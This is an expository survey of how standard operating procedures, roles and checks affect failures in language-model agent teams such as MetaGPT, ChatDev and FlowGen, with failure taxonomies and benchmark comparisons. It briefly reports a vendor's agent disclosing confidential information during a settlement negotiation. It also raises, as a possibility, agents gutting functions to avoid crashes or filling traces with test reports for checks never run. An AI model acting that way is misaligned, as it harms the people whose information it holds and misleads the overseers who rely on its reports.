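# Standard operating procedures in language-model agent teams and their measured effect on failures

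## Agent teams, their procedures and how their failures are counted

A language-model agent is a language model with a set of instructions, a running record of its own work and, usually, tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent team is several agents exchanging messages or files to finish one task. A team can split a long job into shorter ones, its members can work at the same time, and each has to keep track of only its own part. But in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) noted that teams at the time often did little better than one agent working alone, or than running a model several times and keeping the best answer.

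Some agent teams decide who does what as they work. Others follow a standard operating procedure (SOP), a term from factories, hospitals and armies for a routine written in advance. In an agent team, the SOP is everything the developer fixes before the run about how the agents will work together. It is still unclear whether SOPs remove a team's failures or only move them to a different stage of the work.

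### The four parts of a procedure

An SOP sets an order of steps, the roles, the message formats and the checks.

The order of steps determines which agent works when. In ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, work moves from design to coding to quality assurance. The order is tied to the team's topology, meaning who passes work to whom and whether anyone can send it back. MetaGPT, another imitation software company, works as an assembly line. Other teams have a central supervisor that assigns jobs. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores across several apps, each agent under the supervisor operates one service, such as Gmail or Spotify.

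A role specification is the part of an agent's instructions that covers its responsibilities and what it may decide. A role is mostly a passage in the agent's prompt. HyperAgent, a team for repairing software, has a planner that directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. If all four run on the same underlying model, they differ only in their role passages and the tools that come with them.

Message formats govern the handoff, the point where one agent passes work and information to the next. They require the agent to send a structured message, such as a requirements document or a set of named fields, rather than whatever prose it has produced.

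A check, or verification step, is an inspection of the output before work continues or ends. Another agent can read the code, or a test program can run it.

Any of these parts can be requested in a prompt or enforced by the surrounding software. A tester told in its prompt to run the code before approving it may still approve without running anything, unless the software blocks approval until the tests have run. Two teams can therefore have the same written procedure and follow it to very different degrees.

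Some proposals for supervising powerful AI also depend on how much a procedure can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) set out the basic idea in an October post, *Capability amplification*, which asked how to turn a weak system into a stronger one by having many copies of it work together. A system that can't tell whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water may still know how people measure solubility and how much of each dissolves in a litre, and whoever asks it those smaller questions can work out the answer. Where the copies are copies of a person, Christiano called this in some sense "the fully general problem of organizing human collaborations". His hard case is a textbook on general relativity, written by copies of someone who has one day to work and has never met calculus. Possibly no copy can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding has to be spread over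 a great many of them, and they must still produce correct sentences together. If nobody can design a procedure by which the copies manage a task, amplification can't achieve the task either. Today's agent teams are small and crude compared with what Christiano had in mind, but researchers can at least use them to measure how far organisation makes up for the limits of each member.

### Building a list of failures

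An agent team's failures are harder to count than a program's crashes because they may not appear in an error log. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing agent teams, wrong runs often finished without a hard error signal. To find these failures, someone has to read the trace, the full record of one run.

Later studies repeatedly reuse the list of failures in MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues. The team started without a list and had six annotators read about 150 traces from five systems (HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT), with more than 30 traces from each system and an average of over 15,000 lines per trace. The annotators used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which readers label whatever they notice, compare each new label with the old ones, and continue until new material yields nothing new. Each annotator spent more than 20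 hours reading. The team derived 14 failure modes from the labels.

A list like this is only useful if two people who apply it to the same trace reach the same answer. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. The correction for chance is large when failures are rare. If two readers each mark a certain failure in 10% of traces at random, they will agree on 82% of traces, because both usually say no. If they instead agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues follow a convention that treats a kappa above 0.8 as strong agreement.

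Three of the annotators labelled 15 traces in three rounds of five. Cemri and colleagues gave the results by round in the first version of their paper, from March 2025. Agreement in the first round was very weak, with a kappa of 0.24. The annotators then rewrote the definitions, splitting some modes and merging others, and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on new traces in the next two rounds. Cemri and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.88, which is the average of the last two rounds, so it seems to be based on only ten traces.

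It is still a good result for this kind of work. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) tested a much longer list of 65 failure types on 150 failure reports from the code-hosting site GitHub and 80 from research papers. Their human annotators reached kappas between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the dataset and the aspect of the failure they labelled.

People can't read thousands of traces at this length, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, as a judge to do most of the labelling. Its prompt contained the MAST definitions and some worked examples. They checked the judge against human labels on ten traces, and it agreed with the humans on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Without the worked examples, kappa was 0.58. The judge caught 77% of the failures that the humans had marked, and the humans had also marked 83% of the failures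 it reported. Based on these results, the team let the judge label the rest, and the current dataset holds 1,642 traces.

Nearly all the MAST counts therefore come from labels assigned by a model. A judge that misses about a quarter of the failures can still support a fair comparison between two versions of a team if it misses the same kinds of failure in both. A new procedure might well change which kinds it misses. For example, if the procedure fills the trace with neat test reports, the judge may credit the team with checks it never ran.

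In *MAESTRO*, three additional judge models received the same inputs and failure definitions but still disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred. Those judges saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, whereas the MAST judge works from the trace. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the MAST judge's error, but it is a reason to distrust small differences in failure counts.

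### What is on the list

MAST sorts failure modes into three categories. System design issues, which earlier versions of the paper call specification issues, include agents disobeying the task or their role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not knowing when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment occurs when an agent restarts the conversation, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores what another agent told it, fails to ask about something unclear, or does not do what its own reasoning called for. Task verification covers quality control and the end of the run. The taxonomy also gives the stage or stages at which each mode can occur (before, during or after the main work).

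Five of the modes bear most directly on procedures.

| Failure mode | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | System design | The team needlessly redoes a step that it has already finished |
| Unaware of termination conditions | System design | The agents don't recognise the conditions that should end the run, and carry on |
| Premature termination | Task verification | The run ends before the agents have exchanged the information or reached the goals that the task needs |
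| No or incomplete verification | Task verification | Nobody checks the output, or someone checks only part of it, such as whether a game's code compiles but never whether the game is playable |
| Incorrect verification | Task verification | Someone does check, but the check fails to catch what is wrong |

Some of these modes are so closely related that a change to the team can easily turn one into another. A strict stopping rule may keep a team from running on forever but make it stop too early. If a team has no checker, its verification failures all count as missing verification. With a bad checker, many of the same runs would count as incorrect verification, although the customer would receive the same broken program.

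In the April 2025 version of the paper, system design issues made up about 42% of labelled failures, inter-agent misalignment 37% and task verification 21%. In the March version, which used 151 traces, task verification made up 31%. These shares depend on which teams and tasks were included.

MAST also omits many kinds of failure. Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, and 63% fell into types with no MAST counterpart. The GitHub failures were concentrated in tools, programming interfaces and infrastructure, which MAST was never meant to cover. All 14 MAST modes have a match in Li and colleagues' longer list, and they grant that MAST draws finer distinctions about coordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier failure studies, including MAST, assume that the agents share a workspace or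 work for the same person or organisation. That assumption is usually true for a team that follows one developer's SOP, so this limitation matters little here.

### Why the failure rates don't make a ranking

Cemri and colleagues also reported how often whole runs failed, meaning the team did not achieve the task's goal. In the April 2025 version of their paper, failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, models from 2024.

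| Team | Benchmark | Failure rate, March 2025 version | Failure rate, April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Test-C | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| HyperAgent | SWE-Bench Lite | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| ChatDev | ProgramDev | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Magentic-One | GAIA | no figure | 62.0% |
| MetaGPT | ProgramDev | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| AG2 | GSM-Plus (March), OlympiadBench (April) | 15.2% | 41.0% |

Cemri and colleagues say that the failure rates in the last column are not directly comparable, so the column doesn't show that AG2 is the best system. In March they tested AG2 on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems, and it failed 15.2% of the time. In April they reported a 41% failure rate on OlympiadBench, which has competition problems. The change of benchmark is the obvious explanation for the increase. AppWorld's agents were operating apps and HyperAgent's were repairing real software, and nobody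 knows how AG2 would have done at either.

Only MetaGPT and ChatDev share a benchmark, a set of small programming tasks called ProgramDev. MetaGPT led by 41 points in the March version and by about 7 in the April version, five weeks later. Whatever caused the change, such an unstable gap is weak evidence that one company workflow is better than another.

### Task success and the failure profile

A failure rate of this kind measures task success, meaning whether the program works or the answer matches the key. A study can also measure the failure profile, which is how often each failure mode occurs in a set of traces. Either measure can improve without the other improving.

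A run can end well and still contain serious failures, which checks of the outcome alone can miss. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs with agents built on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the agents worked for separate people or firms. In one scenario, a client's agent and a vendor's agent settled a dispute over a breached service contract. Both filed the same settlement of $24,000, and it passed all ten outcome checks. But while reaching it, the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the incident, and that agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

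MAST failure modes also appear in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out investigations, gives MAST labels for failed and successful traces of three newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of the failed traces and 59% of the successful ones, so it is a weak predictor of how a run will end. Some repetition may just be exploration. Incorrect verification was much more common in failed traces (66%) than in successful ones (14%). The gap was also wide for Kimi-K2 (83% against 43%) and GPT-OSS-120B (94% against 50%).

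Based on these numbers, a procedure that eliminates repetition might save money without producing many more right answers, while one that improves checking seems more likely to produce them. The evidence for checking is somewhat weaker than it looks, because when a team checks its answer and the answer is wrong, the check has failed more or less by definition. Part of the link between incorrect verification and failure therefore comes from the label itself.

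### Displacement and unmasking

A hypothetical removals company uses an agent team to answer emails asking for a quote. One agent reads the email, another works out a price, and a third checks the price and sends the reply. Out of 100 runs, one per email, 40 never produce a price because the agents keep rereading the email, a failure called step repetition. The other 60 runs reach the checker, which lets a wrong price through in 18 of them, a failure called incorrect verification. The remaining 42 customers get a correct quote.

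The company now adds an SOP that requires the first agent to fill in a form once and hand it on. Only 10 runs stall. Of the 90 that reach the checker, 27 go out with a wrong price and 63 produce a correct quote. Task success has risen from 42% to 63%, but the mix of failures has changed in an alarming way. Wrong prices have risen from 18 to 27, and from 31% to 73% of all failures.

The checker passed a wrong price in 30% of the runs that reached it, both before and after. Its failures became more common only because more runs got that far. This is unmasking, in which removing an early failure lets runs get far enough to show a later one that was already likely.

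Now suppose that the form has no field for stairs. The pricing agent is never told that a customer lives on the third floor, and the checker, which sees only the form, can't catch the error. Of the 90 runs that reach the checker, 45 end in a wrong price. Success is 45%, barely better than with no procedure, and wrong prices have largely replaced stalled runs. This is displacement, in which the procedure reduces one kind of failure but itself causes another. The company should fix the form in this case, whereas with unmasking it should keep the form and improve the checker.

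Procedures can cause failures in real teams. *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for running published agent teams, includes an analysis of error logs from AgentVerse, a team that recruits its own members. To recruit them, a model has to list a set number of agents in an exact layout. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, format mistakes accounted for 57% of the errors on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 53% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. In the runs with these mistakes, the team never produced a final answer. The researchers picked this case because it was an outlier, and a stronger model might have far less trouble with the layout. Error logs also don't show which failures a format prevents. Measuring that requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed.

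Failure profiles from before and after a change, such as those Cemri and colleagues drew up when they altered the roles and architecture of existing teams, are not enough to distinguish displacement from unmasking. Percentages of all failures are especially misleading, because when one mode becomes less common, the others' shares grow even if their counts stay the same. Counts per run are better, and rates among the runs that reached a given stage are better still. In the removals example, those rates are enough to tell the two apart. But they can also mislead, because the emails that used to stall the team may have been the complicated ones, and complicated moves are harder to price. The rate of wrong prices would then rise even if the form caused no errors. The cleanest test is to give the later agents the same emails and the same correct notes on each, once in free prose and once in the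 form, and count the wrong prices.

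## How MetaGPT and ChatDev encode a software company's workflow

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, imitate software companies that follow the waterfall model, in which a team finishes the requirements, design, code and tests one after another. They differ mainly in what one agent gives to the next, which is easiest to see by following a single request through each system. The example here is "Create a snake game", the whole prompt for one of the tasks on which Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) tested MetaGPT.

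### A snake game in MetaGPT

MetaGPT has five roles. Each agent starts with a name, a goal, constraints and the skills for its job, so the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code.

The product manager turns the four-word request into a product requirements document (PRD) with fixed headings. It covers the goals, an analysis of competing products, required features, and user stories such as "As a player, I want to see my score so that I can try to beat it". The product manager has to invent most of this, because the request leaves out details such as whether the snake dies when it hits a wall. The rest of the team then builds the game that the PRD describes.

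The architect reads the PRD and writes a system design. The design lists the software libraries and files, and defines the data structures and interfaces, which are the classes and functions with their exact names and inputs. It also charts which parts of the program call which, and in what order. For the snake game, there might be one file for the snake, one for the food and one for the screen. Because the architect fixes the names in advance, code in one file can call code in another even though the engineer writes the files separately.

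The project manager breaks the design into a list of tasks, one for each code file. The engineer writes the code for each task and, in the full version of MetaGPT, also runs it and fixes errors. The test engineer then writes unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of the code) and looks for bugs to fix.

The agents publish these documents to a shared message pool instead of sending them to each other directly. Each role subscribes to the documents that concern it, which lets the architect ignore the test engineer's output. An agent acts only once everything it depends on has arrived, so the architect can't start before there is a PRD. This rule doesn't affect the quality of the documents, and if the PRD describes the wrong program, the architect will design the wrong program.

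Something like this appears in the paper's worked example, though probably by accident. The user asks for a Python app for drawing an image, but the PRD describes a colour meter that shows the red, green and blue values under the mouse. The architect designs a package called "color_meter" and, under a heading for anything unclear, writes that the requirement is clear. The code is then for a colour picker with black as its default, which would suit a drawing app better. The final screenshot shows a drawing app. The most likely explanation is that Hong and colleagues combined documents from two different runs. If so, the example is not evidence of a fault in MetaGPT, but the mismatch is easy to miss because each document looks sensible by itself.

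### The same game in ChatDev

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure in *ChatDev* a chat chain. It has three phases (design, coding and testing), divided into five subtasks: design, code writing, code completion, code review and system testing. Each subtask is a conversation between two agents, an instructor that says what to do and an assistant that does it.

For the snake game, a chief executive and a chief technology officer would first discuss what to build. A programmer would write the code, then fill in any functions left as placeholders. A reviewer would read the code without running it and tell the programmer what to fix. Finally, a tester would run the game and report any errors.

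The developers prompt the two agents only at the start of each subtask, and the agents then talk unattended. Such pairs tend to swap roles, repeat instructions or send empty replies. To prevent this, Qian and colleagues give both agents similar opening instructions that cover the subtask, the roles, the available tools, the rules of the conversation, when to stop and what to avoid.

A conversation ends when the assistant begins a message with the agreed marker `<SOLUTION>`, and the software takes that message as the outcome of the subtask. If the marker never comes, the subtask ends after two code modifications that change nothing or after ten rounds. These rules target the stopping failures in MAST but can't rule them out, because an assistant may send the marker too early, and a pair still arguing at round ten has to stop with whatever code it has.

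During a phase, the agents can see everything they have said in it. Only the solutions go forward to the next phase, so that the agents aren't overloaded with old conversation. The programmer therefore learns what the executives decided about the snake game but not their reasons.

Qian and colleagues also designed a pattern of conversation called communicative dehallucination. By hallucination they mean code that is incomplete, doesn't run or doesn't meet the requirements, and they found that it often follows from a vague instruction. Their remedy is to have the assistant ask for details before it answers. If the reviewer says that the game is missing a dependency, the programmer asks which package and which class, gets the exact names, and only then changes the code. In a notation close to theirs, with I for the instructor and A for the assistant, the two patterns are:

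Ordinary: ⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩ ↻

With dehallucination: ⟨I → A, ⟨A → I, I ⇝ A⟩ ↻, A ⇝ I⟩ ↻

A straight arrow is an instruction or request, a wavy arrow is a response, and the circular arrow means the exchange can repeat. The inner brackets enclose the assistant's questions. ChatDev uses this pattern in code completion, review and testing.

To see what each part contributed, Qian and colleagues stopped the chain early or removed parts of it. They measured completeness (the share of programs with no placeholder code), executability (the share that compile and run) and how closely the code matches the request, scored with a model that compares texts. They multiplied the three numbers together to get "quality".

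| Version of ChatDev (GPT-3.5) | Completeness | Executability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after code writing | 0.410 | 0.770 | 0.251 |
| Stops after code completion | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.369 |
| Stops after code review | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.372 |
| Full chain, with system testing | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.395 |
| Full chain without dehallucination | 0.470 | 0.840 | 0.309 |

Dehallucination seems to help, although removing the role descriptions hurt results more. The later phases, review and testing, raised executability from 0.74 to 0.88, but completeness fell from 0.625 to 0.56, so a few more of the finished programs contained placeholders. One possible reason is that a programmer can stop a crash by emptying the function that causes it. None of these measures would detect a snake game in which the snake runs straight through its food, and Qian and colleagues say that a vague request for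 a snake game produces only a basic one.

ChatDev puts every request through the same phases in the same order. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Think-on-Process* that this is too rigid. They had a model write a new order of phases for each task, then ran these orders on ChatDev's code. Most of the 1,000 orders didn't produce a program that compiled. Some put testing before coding, and others contained phases that nobody had defined, such as "UsernameSet". Success rose when the model's prompt also described orders that had worked before, from 30% to 67% for games with GPT-3.5. The comparison didn't include ChatDev's standard chain, so it doesn't show whether a tailored order beats the fixed one.

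### Documents and dialogue

Both systems follow a written procedure, but MetaGPT's agents hand over documents, while ChatDev's agents work through conversation and hand over whatever they agreed.

Hong and colleagues chose documents because they worried that messages would change a little each time they were passed on, as in the telephone game. A fixed set of headings makes it harder to leave something out. The shared pool is supposed to make questions between roles unnecessary. The drawback is that MetaGPT has no step in which the architect asks the product manager a question, so if the PRD doesn't mention walls, the architect has to guess.

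A ChatDev agent can ask questions only of its partner in the current subtask. The design conversation is over by the time the programmer discusses the code with a reviewer. The chain also doesn't require the agreed design to list file names or functions, so details from the conversation can easily be left out of the solution.

The message pool may matter less than the documents themselves. *MASLab*, which rebuilds MetaGPT for its own codebase, calls the overall effect of MetaGPT's communication system "negligible" and replaces that system with a simple line of agents, each passing its work to the next.

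### MetaGPT's own comparison with ChatDev

Hong and colleagues compared the two systems on seven of the 70 programming requests in SoftwareDev, a set they had written.

| Average per task | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections needed | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Running time (seconds) | 762 | 541 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 251.4 |
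| Tokens per line of code | 248.9 | 124.3 |

People rated executability as 1 if the program didn't work, 2 if it ran but had flaws, 3 if it was nearly perfect and 4 if it was flawless. A human correction is a manual fix, typically of up to three lines, for problems like a wrong class name. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. Hong and colleagues emphasise that MetaGPT used half as many tokens per line of code, but that measure favours long programs, and a 250-line snake game isn't better than an 80-line one if both work.

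MetaGPT scored higher than ChatDev on six of the seven tasks and tied on the other, a program for displaying Excel files. Seven tasks is a very small sample, but if the two systems were equally good, one of them would win all six untied tasks only about one time in 32.

The sample is also mostly small games (five of the seven tasks), which many people have programmed and the model has probably seen in training. A version of MetaGPT that didn't run its own code scored 3.67 in this comparison but only 3.36 over all 70 tasks, so the seven may be a little easier than the rest. ChatDev has no score for all 70.

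The figures also don't quite agree. The task-by-task scores that Hong and colleagues list average 2.1 for ChatDev and 3.9 for MetaGPT, but their summary gives 2.25 and 3.75. Seven whole-number scores can't average exactly 2.25 or 3.75, so the summary must come from different runs or from several people's ratings, and Hong and colleagues don't explain which.

The scoring is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues report no kappa or other measure of agreement between raters, and the line between "nearly perfect" and "flawless" is subjective. They also chose the tasks, designed the scale and built one of the two systems. This could favor their system without any cheating, because people who build a system know how to set it up and phrase requests that suit it, and they rarely know a competitor's system as well.

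Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, got the opposite result in their own comparison. They used requests from a set of 1,200 that they had compiled, and ran every system on GPT-3.5. ChatDev's programs ran 88% of the time, compared with 41% for MetaGPT's. Human judges who compared the programs in pairs preferred ChatDev's in 88% of cases and MetaGPT's in about 8%. The choice of model may explain some of the reversal, since MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 but only 2.8 with GPT-3.5 in a separate test by Hong and colleagues on five tasks.

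ChatDev also scored higher than MetaGPT in later tests, though both scores were much lower than before. *Co-Saving* (2025), a paper on keeping agent teams within a resource budget, reports executability of 0.37 for ChatDev and 0.11 for MetaGPT. Even this measure somewhat overstates how well weak systems perform, since a program that leaves out the difficult parts may still compile and run.

The most careful of these tests, *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is by researchers who had built neither system. They criticise SoftwareDev for its vague requests and reliance on human ratings. They wrote 244 detailed requirements for 46 existing web projects and checked the results with 703 automated tests that click and type like a user. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatDev met 44.7% of the requirements and MetaGPT 5.4%, while the model alone met 48.7%. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT met none.

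MetaGPT failed almost completely with every model, which suggests a common cause. Its scores therefore probably don't measure how well it programs. The tests find buttons and text boxes by fixed labels, and MetaGPT's agents could lose those labels at several points as they rewrite the user's requirements into their own documents. If that is the cause, the procedure is at fault, but losing labels is a much narrower failure than being unable to build a web page.

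Hong and colleagues also tested MetaGPT on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with automated tests. It solved 85.9%, against a published 67% for GPT-4 alone. But when they reran GPT-4 alone in an appendix, it solved 81.2%, just because they extracted the code from its replies more carefully. MetaGPT without its code-running loop solved 81.7%, so the roles and documents added almost nothing on these short problems. That isn't surprising, since a ten-line function needs little design work. *MASLab* also reports that MetaGPT's existing structure couldn't be applied to HumanEval at all.

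### The same roles under three processes

Comparing MetaGPT with ChatDev can't show the effect of the order of steps, because the two also differ in roles, prompts and message formats. Lin, Kim and Chen (2024) built FlowGen, described in *SOEN-101*, to isolate the effect of the process. It has a requirement engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester, all running on GPT-3.5 with the same prompt template, and it can arrange them in three ways.

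Under waterfall, the agents work through requirements, design, code and tests in that order. Under test-driven development, the tester writes the tests before the developer writes the code. Scrum, a method built around short cycles of work and frequent meetings, adds a fifth agent, the scrum master. The agents first meet to comment on the problem, and each can see the others' comments. The scrum master turns the discussion into a task list, the agents do the work in sequence, and then they meet again to decide whether the code is ready.

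In all three versions, other agents review each piece of work and its author revises it. If the code fails the tester's tests, the developer gets up to three attempts to fix it before the whole process starts over. The tester never sees the benchmark's own tests.

Lin, Kim and Chen used HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 427 simple Python problems, and versions of both with many more tests per problem (marked ET). They ran everything five times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first submission, with the standard deviation across runs.

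| | GPT-3.5 alone | Waterfall | Test-driven | Scrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 64.4 ± 3.7 | 69.5 ± 2.3 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 75.2 ± 1.1 |
| HumanEval-ET | 49.8 ± 3.0 | 59.4 ± 2.5 | 60.0 ± 2.1 | 65.5 ± 1.9 |
| MBPP | 77.5 ± 0.8 | 76.3 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 82.5 ± 0.6 |
| MBPP-ET | 53.9 ± 0.7 | 51.1 ± 1.7 | 52.8 ± 0.7 | 56.7 ± 1.4 |

Waterfall and test-driven development are the cleanest comparison because they have the same agents and differ mainly in when the tester works. Their scores are almost identical, and on MBPP neither beat the model working alone.

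Scrum outperformed waterfall in every comparison, but it changes more than the order of the steps. It also adds an agent and extra meetings, giving the model more chances to work on each problem. Removing the meetings lowered Scrum's score by 1.6 points on HumanEval and 3.1 on MBPP, but it still beat waterfall, so some of its advantage must come from elsewhere. The different wording of its prompts, which use "user stories" instead of "requirements", may contribute.

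The three processes removed most of the code that couldn't run but did not fix faulty reasoning. In one run on HumanEval, GPT-3.5 alone produced 18 programs with syntax errors and 11 that failed because of a wrong or missing name. Under the processes there were no syntax errors and between one and four name errors. But programs that ran and gave the wrong answer rose from 36 to 39 under waterfall and test-driven development, and to 38 under Scrum. GPT-3.5 alone did unusually badly in this run, failing 70 of the 164 problems when its average was about 58, so the drop in crashes is probably somewhat exaggerated.

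The processes also caused failures. One MBPP problem asks for a function that checks whether a dictionary (a Python structure that stores labelled values) is empty. GPT-3.5 alone wrote one line and passed. The waterfall and test-driven teams gave the function a more descriptive name, which the benchmark's test didn't recognise, and added a check that rejects any input that isn't a dictionary. The test mistakenly supplies a different kind of object. Lin, Kim and Chen blame the benchmark for such cases. They are right about the faulty input, but the renaming is harder to excuse, because the problems specify the function's name and a customer's other software would break if it called the function by that name.

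They then removed one activity at a time. Removing requirements, design or code review changed the scores by less than three points and sometimes raised them, but removing testing lowered them drastically.

| Problems solved without the testing step | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone, for comparison | 64.4 | 77.5 |
| Waterfall | 30.5 | 52.7 |
| Test-driven | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| Scrum | 61.0 | 56.0 |

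Without testing, all three teams did worse than the model alone. The other steps seem to have introduced errors that testing then caught. Design and review did help in another way, by leading the developer to write more code for handling unexpected inputs. That code doesn't raise benchmark scores and, in cases like the dictionary problem, lowers them.

CodeT, which doesn't use a team of agents, does about as well as Scrum. It has a model write several versions of a program along with its own tests, and keeps the version that does best on them. CodeT solved 75.7% of HumanEval and 79.9% of MBPP, against 75.2% and 82.5% for Scrum. Adding CodeT to Scrum raised Scrum's scores to 79.3% and 83.8%, the best results in the study.

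All of this work used short, mostly algorithmic problems. Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, tried something similar with whole projects, rebuilding MetaGPT to follow waterfall, agile (the family of methods that includes Scrum) or the V-model, in which each stage of development has a matching stage of testing. They ran 11 projects under each process with four models, for 132 runs. Waterfall was the most efficient, the V-model produced the most code, and agile produced the best code but used more computing resources. They ran each combination only once, and based the quality scores on counts of bugs and untidy code rather than on a fixed set of tests.

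Agile methods did better on quality in both studies, but they also gave the agents more rounds of work. Neither study gave waterfall the same amount of computing for extra attempts, so the advantage may come from the additional computing rather than the process.

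## What assigned roles contribute

The agents in a team often run on the same model, so a role specification changes how an agent uses the model's knowledge without giving it knowledge the others lack. The specification narrows the task, so that MetaGPT's architect writes a design and leaves the code to another agent. It usually also determines what the agent reads, and it may reserve a decision for that agent, such as whether the team's work is ready to submit. Most researchers studying what roles contribute have removed whole agents, which changes the tasks, the reading and the decisions all at once.

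### Removing agents from MetaGPT

Hong and colleagues gave the same two programming tasks to five versions of the MetaGPT team, all of which included the engineer. They again scored executability from 1 to 4 (flawless) and counted human corrections.

| Team | Lines of code | Cost | Human corrections | Executability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
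| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Neither of the lone engineer's programs worked. Both of the four-role team's programs got the top score, for 51% more money.

The steps in between are uneven. Adding a project manager to the engineer and product manager cut the corrections from 6.5 to 3.5 but left executability at 2.0. When the team also had an architect, adding the project manager raised executability from 2.5 to 4.0. This makes some sense, because the project manager turns the architect's design into a list of coding tasks. But the averages cover only two programs, so one program moving up one grade adds half a point, and a lucky run could produce much of this pattern. The "flawless" programs also needed 2.5 corrections on average, which is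 strange. Perhaps people rated them after making the corrections.

Hong and colleagues tested five of the eight possible teams made up of an engineer and up to three other roles. They left the test engineer, MetaGPT's fifth role, out of this experiment.

A more basic problem is that each role comes with a document. A team without a product manager has no requirements document, and a team without an architect has no list of files or function names. The lone engineer had to work straight from the user's request. The improvement may therefore come from having written requirements and a design, whoever writes them. Hong and colleagues didn't test a single agent that writes the same documents in the same order before coding.

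Studies of other teams also remove an agent's instructions and its step in the procedure along with its role, so the large effects they report can't be attributed to the role alone. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) describes a team that translates whole software projects from one programming language to another. Its results on tests of the translated code fell by 22.7% without the agent that analyses the project, and by 30.3% without the agent that validates the translation. Without the validator, the translator had to check its own work in the same context window, and it took more steps and got into more loops. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a team that answers questions from public data, in which an orchestrator covered for whichever agent was missing. Even so, the team without its analysis agent lost between 76% and 100% of comparisons with the full team, depending on the model.

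### Deleting only the role descriptions

Qian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of roles by deleting them from ChatDev's system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives before a conversation starts, while keeping its phases and conversations. This hurt performance more than any other change they tried. Quality fell from 0.395 to 0.221, executability from 0.88 to 0.58, and the match between code and request from 0.80 to 0.74. Completeness barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.54. The whole chain without roles scored lower on quality than a chain with roles that stopped as soon as the programmer had written the code (0.251), so review and testing didn't make up for the missing roles.

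Qian and colleagues read the agents' conversations to find out why assigned roles made a difference. A programmer agent whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built programs with windows and buttons, but without the role it wrote programs that ran only from the command line. A reviewer assigned the role of careful bug-finder was more likely to find bugs, while a reviewer without a role made general remarks that led to few changes.

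These descriptions include product requirements as well as job titles. A preference for graphical interfaces, for example, is a requirement that the customer may never have written down, and the developers could have put it in the task instead. Deleting the roles therefore also deleted part of the specification. It is only a guess, but the fall in executability may also be somewhat exaggerated, because a command-line program that waits for typed input could fail an automatic check of whether it runs.

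*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more controlled version of this test. In the team with roles, a planner breaks a problem down, an executor solves it and a reviewer decides whether to submit the answer. An evaluator that has the correct answer then passes or fails the submission, and gives a hint after a failure. The team can go through this cycle up to six times. In the team without roles, all three agents get the same prompt, which describes each one as one of three agents solving the problem together and instructs it to continue the work. Both teams have the same order of turns, number of model calls and evaluator. The study tested three open-weight models (gemma-4, gpt-oss and Llama-3.3) on competition problems from Omni-MATH, and two of the three on college science problems.

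The roles did divide the work. On Omni-MATH, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles with roles and about 85% or more without them. Most of the difference came from the planner, whose role forbids it to answer. Without roles, every agent was also prompted for its current best answer, which must account for some of the difference.

But dividing the work didn't improve the team's first submitted answer. On Omni-MATH, gemma-4 and Llama-3.3 were equally accurate with and without roles, and gpt-oss scored five points higher without them.

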